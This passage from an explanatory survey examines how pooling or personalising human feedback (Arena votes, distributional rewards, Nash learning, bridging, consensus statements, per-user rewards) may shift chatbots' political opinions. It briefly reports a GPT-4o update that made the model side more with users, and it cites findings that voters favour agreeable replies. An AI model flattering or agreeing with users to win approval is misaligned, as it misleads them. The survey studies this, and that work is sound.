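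These adjustments can remove credit that a model deserves. An explanation of how to solve a problem makes a reply both longer and more useful, and the regression can't fully separate the two. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, similarly notes that adjusting for style can change a ranking without showing whether style is a bias or a sign of quality.

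The preference for length among Arena's visitors also appears in Scale AI's data, where a reply won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its competitor and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

### Arena's method in 2026

Arena still uses style control in its main text ranking, but since August 2025 it has left style control out of its ranking of models with web search by default, because style affects those votes differently. Arena also removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. For comparisons that begin in ordinary chats, it corrects for a tendency to favour the reply on the left and for the advantage of models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to.

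In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. An automated system checks claims against the web. Accuracy and voters' preferences were only weakly correlated, and most of the top models lost points as accuracy gained weight. A reply with no checkable claims can't lose on accuracy, so Arena relies on the votes to penalise evasive answers. The system doesn't check opinions, so it would check a statement about the president's age but not one about whether the president is doing a good job.

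In an independent analysis, Liu (2026) tested how well style alone predicts votes. Given a random winning reply and a random losing one, a predictor based on 11 text features ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time. For pairs of models with similar win rates, the figure fell to 58.5%, but a predictor based on the models' identities reached only 53%. Style may therefore matter most among closely matched models, where a developer has the most to gain from a small advantage.

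One of Liu's features, a simple score for sycophancy, did not predict votes, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an 8.6-point preference for more agreeable replies in Arena's data. A simple text score could easily miss agreement, because a reply can accept a user's claim without flattering language. The same limitation applies to Arena's tone categories, which measure how cheerful a reply is, not whether it agrees with the user.

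### Whether either case shows political drift

The GPT-4o update made the model side more with the person it was talking to, at least in how it responded to their doubts, anger and plans. The experimental Maverick mainly pleased Arena's voters through the length, format and tone of its replies. Neither case shows that a model's political positions changed, because OpenAI reported no political tests of the update and the analyses of Arena didn't measure the replies' politics.

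OpenAI could have tested for political drift by asking the old and new versions of GPT-4o the same questions with and without a statement of the user's views. If the new version agreed more with both landlords and tenants when they stated their views, that would be political sycophancy. If it favoured rent caps more often even when the prompt contained no information about the user, that would be a shift toward one position.

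In its present form, Arena's style control couldn't detect such a shift. If most visitors who asked about rent caps favoured them, a model that supported caps would win more votes, and the regression would treat the gain as part of the model's general quality. Arena could add a measure of political leaning to the regression, as it did with tone, but it would also need to know the voters' own views to tell whether they shared a preference or each favoured answers they agreed with.

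## Trials of other ways to combine feedback

OpenAI and Arena both collected approval from individual users and merged it into a single score. Researchers have tried merging judgments in other ways, or not merging them at all. They have mostly tested these methods for accuracy, safety or fairness, so the likely effect on a model's political opinions usually has to be inferred from how each method works.

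### Keeping, averaging or discarding disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated each on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. An uncensored model had written the replies, and was sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter or as an empathetic person. About three people rated each reply, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases.

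The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets that each handled disagreement differently. They used DPO to train seven small uncensored models on each set, then had GPT-4o mini score the toxicity of the models' new replies from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
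| Keep the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The amount of data may partly explain this, since keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings, while majority voting gave one for each of 1,761 replies and the unanimity rule left about 260 replies. But averaging also gave one rating per reply and did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

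This design also put majority voting at a disadvantage, because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. That may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rater. A panel of 100 people would have a clearer majority, so the 53% figure may not apply to larger panels.

The researchers also trained separate models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware replies about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings gave slightly less toxic replies than those trained on men's. Among the raters, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. However, members of each group agreed with one another only modestly, so no group's ratings reflected a single view.

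These results may not hold for political opinion. Ali and colleagues tested for toxicity and emotional awareness but not for opinion drift. People may disagree about how toxic a reply is, but the training always treated less toxicity as better, so more ratings gave the model a finer measure of something it was supposed to reduce. There is no such agreed direction for rent caps. Even if the data preserve a 60–40 split of opinion, a single model trained on them may still favour the cap.

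### A spread of scores for each reply

An ordinary reward model gives a reply one score, which can't distinguish a reply that everyone finds tolerable from one that half the raters love and half detest. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced alongside their Borda theorem, gives each reply a range of possible scores. In the simpler version, the model learns an average score μ and a spread σ for every reply, and predicts that

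P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. The raters never report a spread. The model infers it from how a reply does against many others. A mediocre reply loses almost every comparison with an excellent one, while a divisive reply wins some of those comparisons and also loses some to poor replies.

Suppose a reply that firmly supports rent caps has an average score of 1 and a spread of 2, while a compromise reply has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The formula predicts that 60% of raters prefer the firm reply. A cautious developer could instead rank replies by a low point in their score distributions, such as the 1st percentile. That score is about −3.7 for the firm reply and −0.7 for the compromise, so the compromise ranks higher.

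Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The replies explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The method had detected that the combined ratings followed conflicting standards.

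The next test used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A more flexible version of the distributional model did so 32% of the time when it used average scores, but only 13% when it used the cautious score. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

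This was a test of safety and accuracy. For political questions, a developer could use the spread to identify replies that divide people, which the researchers recommend examining by hand. Measuring the spread doesn't by itself favour any position, but cautious scoring would probably push a model further toward the middle, because it penalises divisive replies more heavily than the Borda ranking does. A wide spread doesn't prove that raters hold opposing values, because it can have other causes, such as careless ratings.

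### A mixture that no rival beats

Nash learning treats training as a game instead of scoring each reply separately. Two players each choose a reply, and the reply that more people prefer wins. A player may also choose at random, giving each reply a probability. The aim is to find probabilities that win at least half the votes, on average, against any reply. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates it.

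If one reply beats every other in a direct vote, the lottery always picks it. In the first rent-cap population, that reply is the compromise. In the second, where 55 of 100 people rank the cap first, the lottery always picks the reply supporting the cap, although the compromise has the higher Borda score. Adding paraphrases of a reply does not change the total probability of that answer.

A maximal lottery mixes replies when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The lottery then chooses A 20% of the time and B and C 40% each. Against A, for example, this mixture gains as many votes when it picks C as it loses when it picks B. The probabilities needn't match the share of people who like each reply best, so the lottery isn't a form of proportional representation.

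Such circles may be uncommon in left–right politics. A standard result in voting theory is that the median person's favourite position beats every alternative if positions lie along one line and everybody prefers those closer to their own. A maximal lottery would then always choose that position. The model's opinions would probably drift toward those of the median rater, who may be a moderate or may belong to a narrow majority.

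Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the method by training copies of Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 artificial comparisons for each population. With preferences like those in their five-person example, the model trained with ordinary RLHF answered red almost every time, although most people ranked blue first. When the researchers removed green from the options, it answered blue. With the Nash method, in which a model's replies compete against one another during training, the model answered blue in both cases. When preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the Nash-trained model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF-trained model settled on one.

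The test shows that a language model can learn to follow the rule, at least with three possible answers. It measured fairness, in the sense of whether the outputs respected majority preferences, but not drift on political questions. On those questions, the model would also need to estimate majorities for replies that nobody had compared.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

The maximal lottery can ignore 45 people if the other 55 agree. Bridging methods instead look for approval that crosses the usual divide. The best-known example is Community Notes, which lets users of X attach explanations to misleading posts. Other users rate the proposed notes, and X displays those that people with different viewpoints find helpful. The central formula in X's published method is roughly

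predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates all these quantities from the ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. Two people who tend to approve of the same notes get similar viewpoint estimates. If one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the viewpoint term accounts for the difference. Only the remaining approval counts as the note's helpfulness, which must pass a threshold before the note appears.

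For example, suppose there are 100 left-leaning raters with a viewpoint of +1 and 20 right-leaning raters with a viewpoint of −1. Note A has 90% approval in the first group and 10% in the second, while note B has 60% in both. Note A would win an ordinary vote, with 77% approval overall. Ignoring the average and generosity terms, the formula splits A's ratings into 50% general helpfulness and a 40-point partisan effect. Note B has 60% helpfulness and no partisan effect, so it ranks higher.

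Bridging therefore discounts one-sided approval, whereas the Bluesky feed described earlier reduced the weight of prolific users. A chatbot trained with bridging would probably drift toward positions that both camps accept, which could be compromises or facts that each side acknowledges. An evasive answer would succeed only if both camps actively approved of it, which is a stricter test than avoiding last place. But left and right might agree on a reply that most tenants reject, and a formula that detects only the left–right divide would miss the tenants' objection.

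Community Notes selects which notes to display and doesn't train a model, so its results can't show how training a chatbot to win approval from people who usually disagree would change the opinions it expresses. Stray and colleagues' trial of Diverse Approval can't show this either, because it used predicted approval instead of real votes.

### Statements that a divided group accepts

Bridging chooses among existing texts, whereas a language model can write a new one for the people who disagree. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla to do this. The study involved 3,211 people in Britain, in groups of four or five. The method had four steps:

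1. Each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to raise taxes on the rich.
2. The model read the opinions and wrote 16 possible consensus statements.
3. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each statement, given that member's own opinion.
4. The system combined the predictions and chose the statement with the highest group score.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one predicts each person's reaction before combining them, so the developer can choose the combining rule openly. Suppose one statement has predicted ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 2 out of 7, and another has four 5s. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for the least satisfied member. But Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in members' average or lowest ratings when they changed the rule.

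Participants preferred the trained model's statements to those of untrained models more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. The researchers also left some members' opinions out of the model's input without telling anyone. Those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statements, which suggests that the statements reflected the opinions in the input and weren't merely agreeable platitudes.

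A consensus statement can still favour the majority. In an example about lowering speed limits, two people were mostly content with the existing limits and one wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate, then proposed stricter enforcement and more education about fuel use and pollution. It included the third person's reasons but took the majority's position on the limits.

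In a later study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had group members criticise a draft statement before the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and views within groups often moved closer together during the process. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority position, much like the speed-limit example.

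These experiments measured agreement with a statement, and the later ones also measured changes in people's views. They didn't test the opinions the model would express afterwards in an ordinary chat. Bakker and colleagues designed their model to express a particular group's position rather than one of its own, so its opinions would probably shift toward whatever that group can accept. The researchers also removed questions they thought would provoke extremist or discriminatory answers, so the results may not extend to the most bitter disputes.

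### Learning a separate reward for each person

All these methods produce one answer, or one mixture of answers, for a whole group. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues argue in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) that this is a poor choice when people disagree. If 51% of users prefer one reply and 49% another, always giving the first disappoints 49% of them, while giving each reply in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that adapts its reply to the person asking could satisfy them all.

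Training a complete reward model for every user would take far too much data. The researchers instead learn a set of features that all users share, and a separate set of weights for each person:

reward for person h = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

A feature might correspond to length, formality or support for rent caps, although the system learns its features from the ratings and they have no labels. A tenant might have a positive weight on support for rent caps and a landlord a negative one. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, which takes a few dozen comparisons.

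Barreto and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated users who liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the system predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. In a second test, existing reward models were used in place of the simulated users, and the system matched or beat an ordinary reward model in most cases.

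The mathematical analysis also implies that a developer should recruit many raters. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains no matter how many comparisons each one makes, because the raters may not represent other users.

These tests measure predictive accuracy. Counting adverbs is very different from judging a political argument, and the researchers used the personalised rewards only to choose among replies that other models had written, not to train a chatbot. A chatbot trained on such rewards would probably drift toward the views of the person it was addressing, since a landlord's weights would give higher rewards to replies that oppose rent caps.

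### Echo chambers and common ground

Gârbacea argues for personalisation within limits that depend on the subject. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely. Value-laden topics need safeguards, including telling users what the system has inferred and letting them correct it. Factual accuracy, safety information and protection of third parties must stay the same for everyone. A chatbot could explain rent caps more simply to one landlord than to another, but it couldn't misstate the caps' effect on housing supply to please either.

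Learned features could make such limits practical. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can add features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. A developer could then fix the weights on those features for all users and personalise only the weights on style. But the system would first have to separate style from political content, and features learned from ratings may mix the two.

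Critics object that personalised chatbots could create echo chambers. A search engine or feed selects what people read, but a chatbot also interprets it, so it could reinforce a user's beliefs more thoroughly. This worry has some support from tests in which a short user profile made models more sycophantic. Gârbacea replies that developers can require a range of viewpoints, and that many users don't want to be in a filter bubble. But that preference may be hard to learn from thumbs-up ratings if people approve of opposing views in principle but rarely reward replies that contain them.

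Another objection is that people need some common ground to argue productively. If a landlord and a tenant each hear a different account of rent caps, they may not agree on what they are arguing about. Auditors would also struggle to check a system that behaves differently for every user. Gârbacea answers both objections by saying that facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone, and that existing models already behave inconsistently. But shared facts may not be enough, because a chatbot could tell the landlord only about reduced construction and the tenant only about fewer evictions without saying anything false.

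Gârbacea also describes personalisation as helping people with minority preferences without harming the majority. This is plausible for style, since one user's shorter answers don't make another's worse. But political answers can affect other people. For example, a landlord who hears only his own side may vote on a policy that governs his tenants. As evidence of the benefits, Gârbacea offers gains of 15–30% on a benchmark of personalised writing and prediction tasks, which doesn't measure effects on other people.

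The strongest reply to the critics may be that pooling has its own drawbacks. A single model that gives everyone the same cautious answer also narrows public debate, and Gârbacea calls the imposition of majority norms a form of manipulation. Gârbacea cites Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that neutral essays were more common among heavy chatbot users. But that study compared levels of chatbot use, not pooled and personalised training, so it can't show that pooling caused the neutrality. Törnberg and colleagues' pooling experiment is more relevant, but it measured only how alike two models became.

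Pooling feedback can leave a minority without a chatbot that takes its view seriously, and personalisation can leave each user without one that challenges them. The dispute is partly about which of these is worse. Researchers could compare the risks directly by training two copies of a model on the same people's judgments, one with a shared reward and one with individual rewards, and then asking both about politics. Gârbacea's paper reports no experiments, and Barreto and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward only on how well they predicted and satisfied simulated preferences.
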